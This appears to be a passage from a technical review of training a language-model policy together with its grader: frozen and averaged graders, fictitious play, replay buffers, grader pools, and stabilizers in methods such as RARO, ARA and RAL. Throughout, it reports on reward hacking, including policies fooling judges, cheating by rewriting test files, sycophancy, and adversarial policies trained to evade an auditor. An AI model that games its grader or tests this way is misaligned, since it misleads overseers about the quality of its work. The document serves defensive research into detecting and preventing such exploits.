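*EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tested different round lengths. One model with eight billion parameters answers questions and writes a rubric for each question, a list of criteria for a good answer. A smaller judge, frozen throughout, scores the answers against the rubric. The policy trains for K steps with the rubric writer frozen, and then the rubric writer trains for K steps. The rubric writer earns reward when the judge, using its rubric, scores the preferred answer of a pair well above the other. The pairs again come from the policy's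 own outputs, for example a current answer and one from 20 to 100 steps earlier.

| Steps per phase (K) | 2 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's average over 12 benchmarks | 67.9% | 68.5% | 68.6% | 69.3% | 68.7% |

The differences are small, so the method seems to tolerate a wide range of round lengths. Training did not collapse even at K = 100, although in the judge-hacking study every judge was substantially fooled within 50 steps. *EVOLM* used a KL penalty and a third of that study's learning rate, so its policy probably changed less in each step. Its trained rubrics also increasingly specified values that an answer should contain, which leaves less room for style to influence the judge's score.

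Alternation itself added little. Training the rubric writer first and then freezing it permanently gave 68.3%, one point below the best alternating run. Part of that gap came from the training pairs, because current answers can be compared with earlier ones only if the policy changes. When both methods used the same kind of pairs, alternation led by only 0.3 or 0.6 points.

The choice of frozen grader made a much larger difference. A conventional reward model, which outputs a single score and was also fixed for the whole run, ranked 86.4% of answers correctly on a newer version of RewardBench, compared with 46.0% for the trained rubrics and their small judge. Yet the policy trained with the reward model averaged only 59.7%. Li, Xin and colleagues suggest that the policy over-optimized the reward model's score. They also froze their finished rubric writer and used it to train two new policies,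 which averaged about one point more than policies trained with rubrics from GPT-4.1.

### Freezing or averaging?

Freezing the grader makes the reward jump between rounds, while a running average spreads the same change over many updates. Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested both in team games played by simulated agents. A language model turned an operator's instructions into weights for five extra reward terms, such as avoiding collisions. The researchers applied new weights every episode, kept the weights frozen for long phases, or used a running average that moved a fifth of the way towards the new weights each time. The table shows success rates over five runs.

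| Task | No extra reward | New weights every episode | Frozen phases | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering three landmarks | 74.4% | 15.2% | 84.1% | 86.7% |
| Gathering food together | 0.1% | 95.0% | Above 94% | 95.9% |
| StarCraft skirmish | 98.8% | 96.4% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

On the landmark task, both methods turned a collapse into a gain, and the difference between them wasn't statistically significant. The agents learned from a store of 5,000 past episodes, each with the reward it had earned under the weights in use at the time, so every batch mixed contradictory rewards. This probably caused the collapse, and it doesn't happen in most language model training. GRPO, for example, normally scores fresh answers with the current grader. With a simpler learning algorithm, success with new weights at every episode fell only to 75.2%, compared with 80.0% without the extra reward.

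The result for averaging may also depend on a lucky choice of setting. In a preliminary test with one run per setting, the agents finished at 42% when the average moved a tenth of the way each time, 86% when it moved a fifth, and 57.5% when it moved three tenths. If smoothness alone explained the benefit, moving a tenth of the way should have worked at least as well as moving a fifth.

The experiment supports either averaging or freezing as a way to keep a reward steady, but it can't show which is safer against exploits. The language model that set the weights was never trained to catch the agents' faults, so freezing it didn't delay any corrections. When a grader does train against the policy, averaging lets its corrections start to affect the reward immediately, while freezing delays them all until the round ends.

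### Graders that stay fixed on purpose

Some designs never retrain the grader and limit what the policy can gain by fooling it. *AAPA* (Qian, An and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed discriminator that compares the policy's sentences with those of a stored expert answer to the same prompt. It adds the discriminator's score to the objective of an existing training method and keeps that method's reward. On instruction-following tests, this raised the score of a GRPO-trained model with 0.6 billion parameters from 74.1 to 79.6, and that of a four-billion-parameter model from 86.9 to 88.2. The discriminator can still have blind spots, but an answer that exploits one has to score as similar to the expert's answer and also satisfy the main objective.

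In *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025) score a model's output by how well the original input can be recovered from it. For example, the model describes a molecule in words, and a frozen copy of the model then calculates how probable the original molecule is, given only the description. A vague description fits many molecules, so it earns a low reward. The researchers freeze the copy partly "to stabilize the reward landscape". In the next phase the two directions swap, and the improved describer becomes the frozen grader for a model that turns descriptions into molecules.

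An obvious way to exploit this reward is to copy the molecule's formula into the description. Kong and colleagues block this with a fixed check on the output's format, weighted so heavily that an answer in the wrong format can't outscore one in the right format. The check protects the frozen grader from this exploit, but the grader would remain exposed to any exploit that the check allows.

### Defence or delay

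Whether a round ends in time depends on how fast an exploit spreads. Suppose an exploit appears in one answer in a thousand, and its odds rise by 2% with each policy update while the grader is frozen. At the end of the round, engineers collect 1,000 answers.

| Updates in the round | Share of answers with the flaw | Flawed answers among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.27% | About 3 |
| 150 | 1.9% | About 19 |
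| 350 | 51% | About 506 |
| 700 | 99.9% | About 999 |

If the grader is retrained after 50 policy updates, it may see too few examples of the flaw to learn that it is bad. After 150, it has a reasonable number, and nearly all of the policy's answers are still clean, so the policy can return to them easily. After 700, the grader has plenty of examples, but fewer than 1% of groups of eight answers include a clean one for GRPO to reward. The correction then comes too late for this policy, though not for one restarted from its original weights.

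The effect of retraining on those examples depends on their labels. If people, rules or reference answers mark the 19 flawed answers as bad, the next grader can penalize the flaw before it spreads, and freezing has worked as a defence. If the method treats newer answers as better, retraining on the same 19 teaches the grader to reward the flaw, and the next round starts with a worse grader. A frozen grader that is never retrained protects against exploits only to the extent that a reference or a rule limits their reward.

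Ending each round after a fixed K steps also works poorly, because exploits spread at different speeds. The fooled fraction reached 0.3 after 13 to 49 steps in the judge-hacking study, while problems became visible after about 120 steps in *Cooper* and 300 in the experiment by Ye and colleagues. An outside check during the round is a better guide to when to end it. In Hong and colleagues' run with a frozen grader, the reward approached its maximum while accuracy fell, so the accuracy tests they were already running would have shown when to stop.

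## Is it better to remember past opponents than to slow the grader down?

Remembering past opponents works better than slowing the grader when a run cycles because the grader forgets them. A slower grader still forgets, but later. Experiments with language models support keeping old policy outputs but provide almost no evidence about keeping old graders, and no one has yet directly compared memory with a slower grader.

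### Fictitious play

The theory of remembering opponents dates from 1951, when George Brown proposed *fictitious play* as a way to solve zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In each round, each player counts how often the other has made each move and plays the best reply to that mixture.

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1 and a loss scores −1, and both players choose between equally good moves by preferring rock first and paper second. The two players then always make the same move. The table shows what each move would have scored against all the opponent's past moves.

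| After round | Opponent's rocks, papers, scissors | Rock would have earned | Paper would have earned | Scissors would have earned | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Paper |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | Paper |
| 3 | 1, 2, 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 | Paper, by the tie rule |
| 4 | 1, 3, 0 | −3 | 1 | 2 | Scissors |
| 9 | 1, 3, 5 | 2 | −4 | 2 | Rock, by the tie rule |
| 16 | 8, 3, 5 | 2 | 3 | −5 | Paper |

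*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives the full pattern: one rock, three papers, five scissors, seven rocks, nine papers and so on. Each run is two rounds longer than the one before, while the total number of rounds grows much faster, so the averages approach the equilibrium of one third each even though play never stops cycling.

| Rounds played | Share of rock, paper, scissors | Most a new opponent can win per round against the average | Next run |
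|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11%, 33%, 56% | 0.22 | 7 rocks |
| 900 | 31.1%, 33.3%, 35.6% | 0.022 | 61 rocks |
| 90,000 | 33.1%, 33.3%, 33.6% | 0.0022 | 601 rocks |

An opponent who knows the latest move, however, gets a payoff of 1 in every round. This matters for co-training because engineers usually keep only the last policy and the last grader, but the theory's guarantees apply only to the mixture of all the past ones.

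Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages approach equilibrium in every zero-sum game with a finite number of moves. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) summarizes her proof, which is an induction on the size of the game. The proof tracks the players' total regret, which is how much more the two together would have earned so far if each had played the single best reply to the other's average. The averages approach equilibrium if this total grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

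Robinson cut the run into long stretches of equal length. If some move is never a best reply during a stretch, the players are in effect playing a smaller game without it, and by induction the total grows slowly there. If every move is a best reply at some point in the stretch, the earnings of all the moves are close together. The total at the end of the stretch is therefore at most a fixed multiple of the stretch's length, however many rounds came before. After the most recent such stretch, the total grows only slowly from that bounded value, so its average per round tends to zero.

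### How fast do the averages settle?

The usual measure of progress is the *duality gap*, the sum of both players' regret per round. In rock-paper-scissors it is twice the figure in the third column above, and it falls in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds. Robinson's argument guarantees only a much slower decline, of order t^(−1/(m+n−2)) when one player has m moves and the other has n, or t^(−1/18) when each has ten. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate was 1/√t in all games.

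Daskalakis and Pan disproved this with a game that resembles grading. The policy picks one of n exploits, the grader picks one to check for, and the grader wins 1 if the two match. If the players break ties in the least favourable way, the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/n). Jacob Abernethy and two colleagues proved in 2021 that the same game does reach Karlin's rate if the players break ties in a fixed order, so it seemed possible that the slow rate was due only to how ties were broken.

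Convergence can be slow even without ties. Wang built a game with ten moves in which no ties occur after the first round, yet the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/3). The game joins three copies of rock-paper-scissors so that play in one copy cancels progress made in the others. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) then proved in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that for every whole number k ≥ 2, some game with (k + 1)² − 5 moves has a gap that shrinks as t^(−1/k), again without ties after the first round. So no single power of t gives a convergence rate that holds for all games.

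| Game | Rate | Extra rounds needed to cut the gap to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | t^(−1/2) | 100 times as many |
| Wang's ten-move game | t^(−1/3) | 1,000 times |
| A game with 76 moves | t^(−1/8) | 100 million times |
| Ten exploits, least favourable ties | t^(−1/10) | 10 billion times |

Convergence is slow because the players move in discrete steps. With infinitely small steps, the gap falls as 1/t. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) reviews this result and newer variants in which each player anticipates the opponent's next move.

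The averages can keep moving even as the gap shrinks to zero. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, proved that in some games they never stop. Suppose a player chooses left or right and earns 1 if the opponent makes the same choice, but the opponent also has a safe move that pays the player ¼ either way. Any share of left between 25% and 75% is then an equilibrium strategy for the player. Under fictitious play, the player's average share of left keeps swinging across that whole range, and each crossing roughly triples the number of rounds played. The average therefore never settles, although nearly all the values it passes through are equally good.

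These results apply to games small enough to write down as a table, in which players use exact best replies. A few gradient steps on a language model don't produce a best reply, and the worst cases are specially constructed, so the rates don't predict how long a real run will take. But the results do show that remembering past opponents doesn't guarantee fast convergence in general.

### Old outputs and old graders

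In fictitious play, both players respond to their opponent's past strategies. Co-training can apply this to only the grader or only the policy. A replay buffer keeps training the grader on past policies' outputs, while a grader pool computes the policy's reward from past graders' scores. Papers often describe both methods as training on history, but they prevent different failures.

Suppose a policy can write a clean answer, use exploit A, or use exploit B. A clean answer always scores 0.8. An exploit scores 1 if the grader misses it and 0 if the grader catches it. A grader that trains only on the newest outputs stops catching whichever exploit the policy isn't using, so one exploit always scores higher than a clean answer, and the policy alternates between A and B.

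With a replay buffer, the grader trains on exploit B while examples of exploit A are still in its data. If it has the capacity to recognize both, it learns B without forgetting A. Both exploits then soon score 0, so the policy does best with clean answers and the cycle ends.

Each grader in a pool can still forget, but the policy's reward depends on both grader 1, which catches A, and grader 2, which catches B.

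| Answer | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Exploit B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Clean | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Clean answers win because the two graders are used together, although neither catches both exploits. If engineers keep only the newest grader after the run, a new policy can immediately use A against it. Training with a buffer produces a single grader that catches both exploits, if one grader can learn to catch both.

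Lowering the grader's learning rate provides neither benefit. The grader takes longer to learn to detect B and longer to forget A, so the policy goes through the same cycle more slowly.

A lagged copy comes closer to a pool, because its weights are an average of recent graders' weights. When the policy alternates between exploits A and B every 50 updates, a copy with ρ = 0.995 blends the graders that catch A with those that catch B. But graders more than 1,000 updates old together make up only 0.7% of the copy, so if the policy last used A that long ago, the copy retains almost nothing from the graders that caught it. A pool can keep a grader from that time at full weight.

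Equal weights make the pool slow to adapt. If 40 saved graders all miss a new exploit, it keeps outscoring clean answers until more than ten new graders that catch it have joined. The pool can also be exploited when most of its graders catch one exploit but few catch another. If nine of ten saved graders catch exploit A and only one catches exploit B, then B averages 0.9 and beats the clean answer.

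Taking the lowest score instead of the average solves both problems, since a single grader is enough to reject an exploit. But it also rejects a good answer whenever any one grader is wrong about it. If each of ten graders wrongly rejects 5% of good answers, and their mistakes are independent, taking the lowest score rejects about 40% of good answers.

### Past players in GANs

*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* introduced *historical averaging* in 2016 and credited fictitious play as the inspiration. The method adds to each player's loss the squared distance between its current weights and the average of its past weights. In the xy game from the first section, the average over many orbits lies near the centre, so the penalty pulls the weights inward. This damps the swings much as a gradient penalty does, but the method stores no old outputs or graders, so neither player trains against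 past opponents.

*Fictitious GAN* (Ge, Xia and colleagues, 2018) followed Brown's procedure much more closely. It trained the discriminator against the mixed outputs of past generators, and the generator against a series of past discriminators. The paper proved that the generators' average output distribution converges to the data distribution. As in rock-paper-scissors, the guarantee applies to the average, so a user who wants it has to keep the old generators and sample from all of them.

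Paulina Grnarova and colleagues reached a similar design in 2017 from online learning, the study of how to make repeated decisions with little regret. They treated a GAN as a game whose solution is a mixture of generators and discriminators rather than one of each. Their convergence proof covers any generator but only discriminators with one layer. For deep networks, they proposed a practical version that keeps a limited number of past generators and discriminators.

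*Policy-space response oracles*, which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017 for games between learning agents, also choose how much each past player should count:

1. Play every saved policy against every saved opponent and record the average results in a table.
2. Compute a mixture for each side from that table, for example its equilibrium.
3. Train a new player on each side against the other side's mixture, add both to the collection, and repeat.

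With equal weights in step 2, this becomes an approximate form of fictitious play. An equilibrium mixture handles the lopsided pool better because it gives the only grader that catches B at least 20% of the weight, enough to make B unprofitable. Filling in the table takes the most work. With 50 saved players on each side, adding one to each side requires 101 new match-ups, on top of training the new players.

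### Replay in language-model training

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) provides the clearest test of a replay buffer. Its method, Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), trains a language model to reason from experts' answers alone, without a program that checks correctness. The same model acts as both policy and grader. It first reasons about a question and writes an answer as the policy. Then, as the grader, it reads that answer alongside an expert's answer to the same question, reasons again, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie.

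In the mathematics runs, the grader gets a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for declaring a tie and 0 for picking the policy's answer. Picking a winner therefore has a higher expected reward than declaring a tie only if the grader has more than a 55% chance of being right. The policy gets 1 if the grader picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie.

Cai and colleagues adopted a buffer after they saw the policy cycle through a fixed set of tricks that fooled the grader. The buffer stores all past policy answers with the matching expert answers. Half of the grader's training examples come from the buffer and half from the current batch. The policy trains only on fresh answers.

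They then removed one part of the method at a time and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath, a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy on 635 held-out problems.

| Part removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 41.3% |
| Shared model for both roles | 39.4% |
| Option to declare a tie | 38.6% |
| Comparison with the expert's answer | 36.9% |
| Grader's written reasoning | 35.9% |
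| Replay buffer | 35.4% |

The buffer made the largest difference. Without it, the method did no better than plain imitation of the expert answers, which reached 35.7%. Each figure has a standard error of nearly two points from the choice of test problems alone, and the comparison doesn't measure variation between training runs. The order of the last three rows is therefore uncertain, but the choice of test problems is unlikely to explain a drop of 5.9 points.

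The training curves fit the explanation that the grader forgets. Without the buffer, the grader's reward began to swing severely after about 300 steps. The grader eventually output a tie every time, so every policy answer received a reward of 0.6 and the policy had nothing to learn from. The grader in the full method settled at about 70% ties after some 150 steps, so ties aren't harmful in themselves. The final collapse also doesn't directly explain the low accuracy, because Cai and colleagues evaluated the checkpoint that did best on separate validation problems.

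RARO's buffer worked without a slow grader. In the DeepMath runs, the grader's part of the loss counted eight times as much as the policy's. This is the best available evidence that a buffer can steady a run in which the grader learns quickly, although Cai and colleagues didn't test whether a slower grader without a buffer would have done as well. They also compared only two settings, taking half of the examples from the buffer and taking none.

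In a poetry run with a seven-billion-parameter model, the buffer didn't stop the rewards of the policy and the grader from oscillating. The validation score oscillated too, but rose overall. By the end, GPT-5 preferred the policy's poem to the human poet's in 25.0% of cases, compared with 5.9% for imitation. Cai and colleagues suggest that the grader may overfit to passing quirks of the policy, or that the swings may reflect several equally good styles. If styles are the cause, a buffer has little to correct, because none of the styles is a fault and the policy is only moving between them, like the one in the first section that kept switching between tables and prose.

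Ma and colleagues also took half of each grader batch from the past, but they tested a much shorter memory, which held only the last 16 steps of a run. They trained a Qwen model and a Llama model three times each, and kept the number of grader examples and updates the same with and without the memory. The memory raised the average score by 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on the model and the judge, on a scale where 50 means parity with the reference answers. It helped in all 24 combinations of model, judge and test set, but those combinations overlap too much to count as independent evidence.

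A 16-step store has no examples of an exploit that the policy gave up 100 steps ago, so the gain probably comes from something closer to smoothing, which Ma and colleagues' analysis makes precise. They proved that the ideal grader's score for an answer is the logarithm of a ratio, plus a constant for the prompt. The ratio is the teacher's probability of writing the answer divided by the answer's probability among the grader's negative examples. Suppose the teacher writes answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the policy currently does the reverse. If all the negative examples are fresh policy outputs, the ideal grader scores A higher than B by ln 16, or 2.77. If half of them come from a store in which A and B are equally common, the difference is only 2.01. The ranking stays the same, but the reward reacts less to the policy's latest shift.

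A short buffer therefore slows the grader's target somewhat, and remembering and slowing down differ in degree. A longer buffer adds evidence about faults that no longer appear in the policy's output.

Other recent systems use buffers without testing their effect separately. Damani et al. train their grader half on recent outputs and half on a reservoir of older ones. Fanconi et al. keep one buffer of good solutions and another of bad ones. Beigi et al. and Bou et al. also replay old outputs.

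Pools of past graders seem to be rare or absent in the language-model work of 2025 and 2026. All the systems above score the policy with a single current grader or a lagged copy of it. The closest method is an ensemble of reward models trained in parallel on the same data, as in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Such an ensemble can reject an exploit that only some members miss, but its members don't preserve what a grader learned at different stages of a run. The case for grader pools therefore rests on game theory and image GANs.

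### The price of memory

Storage is probably one reason for the imbalance. A thousand answers of 2,000 tokens each take about 8 megabytes, so saving that many at every step for 1,000 training steps takes only 8 gigabytes. A single saved grader with seven billion weights takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and 20 of them take 280 gigabytes. Scoring every answer with all 20 also takes 20 times as much compute as scoring with one. Engineers can sample one grader per batch instead, but then the policy trains against the average of the graders only over many batches. If the saved graders share a base model and differ only in a small set of added weights, the storage problem largely disappears, but scoring with all of them still takes the extra compute.

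Old outputs also become less useful over a long run. In a buffer that keeps everything and samples evenly, each exploit becomes rarer as new outputs are added. If the policy used a trick in all its answers for 50 steps, the trick makes up 5% of the buffer after 1,000 steps and 0.5% after 10,000. The grader may then forget it. In exploratory runs, Ma and colleagues also tried favouring recent comparisons, or those that were hard for the grader when they entered the buffer. Favouring hard comparisons might keep a rare trick in the grader's training samples for longer, but the main results use even sampling.

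The second problem affects graders that learn to tell the policy's outputs from a teacher's. In the example with answers A and B, suppose the policy has improved until it matches the teacher, at 80% and 20%, while the store still holds equal numbers of each. The ideal grader should now score both answers equally, but it scores A higher by 0.77. This reward pushes the policy past the teacher, towards writing A almost every time. The error fades quickly with a 16-step store but lasts much longer in a buffer that never discards anything. Labels based on whether an answer is correct avoid the problem, because a wrong answer stays wrong however old it is.

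A more basic weakness of grader pools is that their members may share the same faults. If ten graders each have an independent 30% chance of missing a given exploit, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. If they miss it for a common reason, the chance is still 30%. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues studied this problem in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), using ensembles of reward models. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately resisted exploitation better than those whose members differed only in their fine-tuning. Neither kind prevented it entirely, because policies found errors that all the members made.

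Graders saved from a single run are likely to be even more alike, because each one continues training from the previous one. If they all accept fluent solutions with arithmetic errors, the policy earns full reward for those solutions whether engineers average the scores or take the lowest.

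## Does a steadier run produce a better grader?

A steadier run sometimes produces a slightly better grader, but in experiments the grader's size, its training examples and outside checks have made larger differences. Some policies have also kept improving while their training curves swung up and down.

Engineers can see from the training curves whether a run is steady. To measure the grader's quality, they have to test whether its scores separate good outputs from bad ones, or whether policies trained on those scores perform better.

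### Lower variance, more bias

Ma and colleagues proved a condition under which a steadier reward is also more accurate. They compare a grader trained only on fresh outputs with one also trained on stored ones. Each grader's average squared error, measured against the ideal reward for the current policy, is the variance of its scores across training runs plus the square of its bias, which is how far its average score lies from the ideal.

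Stored outputs can reduce the variance, but they add bias because they come from earlier policies. If they cut the variance from 0.10 to 0.06 and add a squared bias of 0.02, the total error falls from 0.10 to 0.08. With the same cut in variance but a squared bias of 0.05 instead, the total error rises to 0.11.

The proof assumes that the grader trained on fresh outputs is unbiased. It also counts errors only on outputs that the current policy produces, so it doesn't cover the grader's blind spots on other outputs.

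In one of their runs, stored outputs reduced the standard deviation of the grader's accuracy over time from 0.087 to 0.068 and raised the lowest accuracy from 0.414 to 0.461. But this accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the grader ranks the teacher's answer above the policy's, so it should fall towards 50% as the policy catches up with the teacher. Steadier accuracy could mean a better grader, or only a policy that changes more slowly.

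### A grader for spotting reward hacking

Beigi and colleagues report the most detailed tests of stabilizers in a system that combines several. Their method, Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA), protects a frozen model of human preferences by adding a second grader to detect responses with undeservedly high rewards.

In the first stage, a policy they call the Hacker attacks the frozen reward model. Its reward is

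R + 0.5 log A

minus a KL penalty. R is the reward model's score, and A is the new grader's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine. A response with an A of 0.9 loses about 0.05, while one with an A of 0.01 loses 2.3. The attacking policy therefore does best with responses that the reward model overrates and the grader accepts.

The grader, called the Auditor, receives the 4,096 numbers from which the reward model's last layer computes the score, rather than the response itself. These numbers contain information that is missing from the score. In a test on 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with high rewards, the reward model's average scores were 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploits. The grader's averages were 0.89 and 0.21.

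The genuine training examples are responses that people preferred, and the researchers check them against each task's own measure of quality. The bad examples come from the attacking policy. Some of its high-scoring responses are simply good, so the researchers filter them with the formula

S = (1 − C) · G

G measures how far the attack's reward exceeds the preferred response's, as a multiple of the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses. If the rewards are 4 for the attack, 2 for the preferred response and 1 for the rejected one, G is 2. C is the cosine of the angle between two directions in the reward model's internal representation. Both start at the rejected response, and one leads to the preferred response and the other to the attack. If the attack differs from the rejected response in the same way as the preferred one does, C is 1 and S is 0. If the directions are at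 right angles, C is 0 and S is 2, which marks the attack as a likely exploit.

Four stabilizers control the first stage:

- For the first 200 steps, the grader updates once for every five policy updates.
- After that, a gate lets the grader update only when its average score for the policy's recent outputs exceeds 0.5.
- A replay buffer holds up to 1,000 likely exploits that the grader missed, and discards those it has since learned to recognize.
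- The policy trains against an averaged copy of the grader, with ρ = 0.995.

In the second stage, the grader stays frozen and a new policy starts from the original weights. The policy's reward is R multiplied by A², or by A³ for programming tasks. With A², a response with an A of 0.9 keeps 81% of its reward, and one with an A of 0.2 keeps 4%.

ARA worked well on the exploits it targeted. On Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the rate of sycophancy, where the model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees, from 34.1% to 67.6%. With ARA the rate was 36.4%, and helpfulness was nearly the same as with ordinary reinforcement learning. ARA also lowered the rate of gaming the tests in programming tasks from 56.9% to 18.4%, compared with 3.8% before reinforcement learning.

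### Changing one setting at a time

Beigi and colleagues then varied each first-stage setting separately. They used AUC, as in the judge-hacking study, to measure how well the grader separates genuine responses from exploits. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the default settings average 0.82 across sycophancy, excessive length and test gaming.

| Setting | Default | Other values, with AUC |
|---|---|---|
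| Policy updates per grader update | 5 | 3 (0.78), 7 (0.81), 10 (0.79) |
| Gate threshold | 0.5 | 0.4 (0.78), 0.6 (0.81), 0.7 (0.80) |
| Size of replay buffer | 1,000 | 250 (0.77), 500 (0.80), 2,000 (0.82) |
| ρ of the averaged copy | 0.995 | 0.990 (0.80), 0.999 (0.82) |
| Warm-up steps | 200 | 0 (0.77), 100 (0.80), 400 (0.82) |
| Weight on evading the grader | 0.5 | 0.1 (0.75), 0.3 (0.80), 0.7 (0.83), 1.0 (0.82) |

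A poor setting for any one stabilizer lowered the AUC by 0.02 to 0.05. Updating the grader more often made it worse, and so did updating it much less often. The averaged copy's setting mattered least. Changing ρ from 0.990 to 0.999 makes the copy's half-life ten times longer, but it changed the AUC by only 0.02.

The largest drop in the table, to an AUC of 0.75, came from giving the attacking policy little incentive to evade the grader, a setting that isn't a stabilizer. The policy probably then produced exploits that were easy to recognize, so the grader learned less from them.

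The choice of bad examples made a larger difference. Randomly chosen examples gave an AUC of 0.58, while the attacking policy's outputs gave 0.74 unfiltered and 0.78 when filtered by G alone. Smaller graders, with 5 to 10 million parameters, reached 0.65 to 0.76, depending on their size and the type of exploit, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 for the 25 to 50 million parameters the researchers chose. Going up to 85 million brought little further gain.

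These ranges aren't directly comparable, though. Choosing the bad examples at random removes a central part of the method, while the stabilizer tests only raise or lower each setting. No run removes the replay buffer or the averaged copy. Dropping only the C part of the filter lowered performance by 0.04, about as much as a poorly set stabilizer. So a moderately wrong stabilizer setting does less harm than a very small grader or badly chosen examples, but running without stabilizers might do much more harm.

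The experiment also doesn't show that steadiness caused the gains, because the results don't include how much each run oscillated. A larger replay buffer, for example, may help by giving the grader more of the exploits it missed, whether or not the run becomes steadier. The smallest differences may also be due to chance, since the comparison doesn't include the spread between runs.

### What the grader had learned

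The AUC of 0.82 applies to the kinds of exploit that the grader trained on. When Beigi and colleagues trained it on one kind and tested it on another, it transferred well between sycophancy and excessive length, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77 in both directions. Transfer to or from test gaming gave AUCs of only 0.55 to 0.62, not far above chance. The same stabilizers were in place, but they couldn't supply examples of a kind of exploit that the attacking policy had never tried.

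The filter depends on C, so the grader might simply have learned to measure C. The researchers ruled this out with a test set in which the exploits had a high C and the genuine responses a low one. On this set, the full method's AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.79, while the AUC of a grader trained on examples selected by C alone fell from 0.70 to 0.57.

The final policy's behaviour is a less reliable guide to the grader's quality. Even with the nearly random grader (AUC 0.58), sycophancy was 49.2%, lower than the 67.6% with ordinary reinforcement learning and the 53.8% with a KL penalty. Test gaming was also lowest with that grader, at 39.6%, compared with 56.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 43.7% with the KL penalty.

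One possible explanation is that multiplying by A² weakens every reward. If the grader gave all responses an A of 0.5, each reward would shrink to a quarter, while the KL penalty would stay the same and become four times as large relative to the reward. The policy would then exploit the reward model less even though the grader couldn't detect exploits.

Much of ARA's benefit also came from the examples that the attacking policy found. When the researchers retrained the reward model on those examples and used it without the separate grader, sycophancy fell to 43.1% and test gaming to 32.3%. With the separate grader, these rates were a further 6.7 and 13.9 points lower.

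### A larger grader or an outside check

In Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), Bou and colleagues tested whether a grader can learn correctness from reference answers alone. The grader reads a question and one answer, without the policy's reasoning, and outputs A for a reference answer or B for a generated one. The policy's only reward is the probability the grader gives to A, or zero if the answer has the wrong format.

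After a warm-up, RAL's gate skips a grader update when a moving average of the grader's accuracy on current examples is above a threshold (75% in most experiments). It can't skip more than a fixed number of updates in a row, usually 50, so a grader that stays above the threshold still trains on the policy's newest outputs from time to time.

The researchers kept the policy and training settings the same and varied the grader's size on three tasks: multiplying four-digit numbers, writing an arithmetic expression that reaches a target, and working out a molecule's formula from a text description of its structure. The second is a version of Countdown-Code, the task in which a policy can cheat by rewriting its test file. Each task had an exact checker, but RAL didn't use it in training. The table gives scores on held-out problems, where 1 is perfect.

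| Task | Small grader | Small grader and checker | Large grader | Checker alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.861 (0.6 billion) | 0.925 | 0.949 (4 billion) | 0.938 |
| Countdown-Code | 0.718 (1.7 billion) | 0.854 | 0.878 (32 billion) | 0.858 |
| Molecular formulas | 0.773 (8 billion) | 0.776 | 0.816 (32 billion) | 0.679 |

The small grader in each row is the same size as the policy. On Countdown-Code, enlarging the grader raised the score by 0.16, and adding the checker to the small grader raised it by nearly as much. On molecular formulas, adding the checker to the small grader hardly raised the score. When all the answers in a GRPO group are wrong, a checker that marks answers only right or wrong provides no signal, but a grader can still give them different scores.

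The large graders' lead over the checker alone is less certain. On multiplication and Countdown-Code, the lead is within the margin of error, and the researchers trained RAL for longer than the runs that used the checker. They also reported the best checkpoint of each run. Direct imitation of the reference answers scored 0.945 on molecular formulas, higher than every other method, but only 0.005 on multiplication.

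The scores of larger graders tracked the size of the policy's errors more closely. On multiplication, the graders' accuracy approached 50% as the policy improved, because a correct product looks the same whoever wrote it. But the graders still gave lower scores to answers with larger errors, so accuracy alone was a misleading measure of them once the policy had learned to multiply.

Damani and colleagues got a different result on Countdown-Code with a grader the same size as their three-billion-parameter policy. The grader's reward alone did not meaningfully improve accuracy, but multiplying it by the result of the test file raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%. The test rewarded correct answers, and the grader removed the incentive to cheat. When the researchers added the two rewards instead, a cheating answer could still earn the reward for passing the test, and the method worked much less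 well.

The difference may come partly from the reference answers. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, 10% of the examples contained cheating. Bou and colleagues generated solutions with GPT-5.5 and kept only those that passed automated checks, including one that the test file was unchanged. They also told the grader whether each answer had changed the test file. So although RAL didn't use a checker during training, a checker had already filtered its data. A larger grader can learn more from good reference answers, but it can't learn correctness from references that are often wrong.

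### Progress with oscillation

Bou and colleagues used RAL's other two stabilizers only in their largest experiment. In it, a policy with 32 billion parameters learned to write abstracts for research grants from the US National Institutes of Health, given only a proposal's title. The grader had 235 billion parameters.

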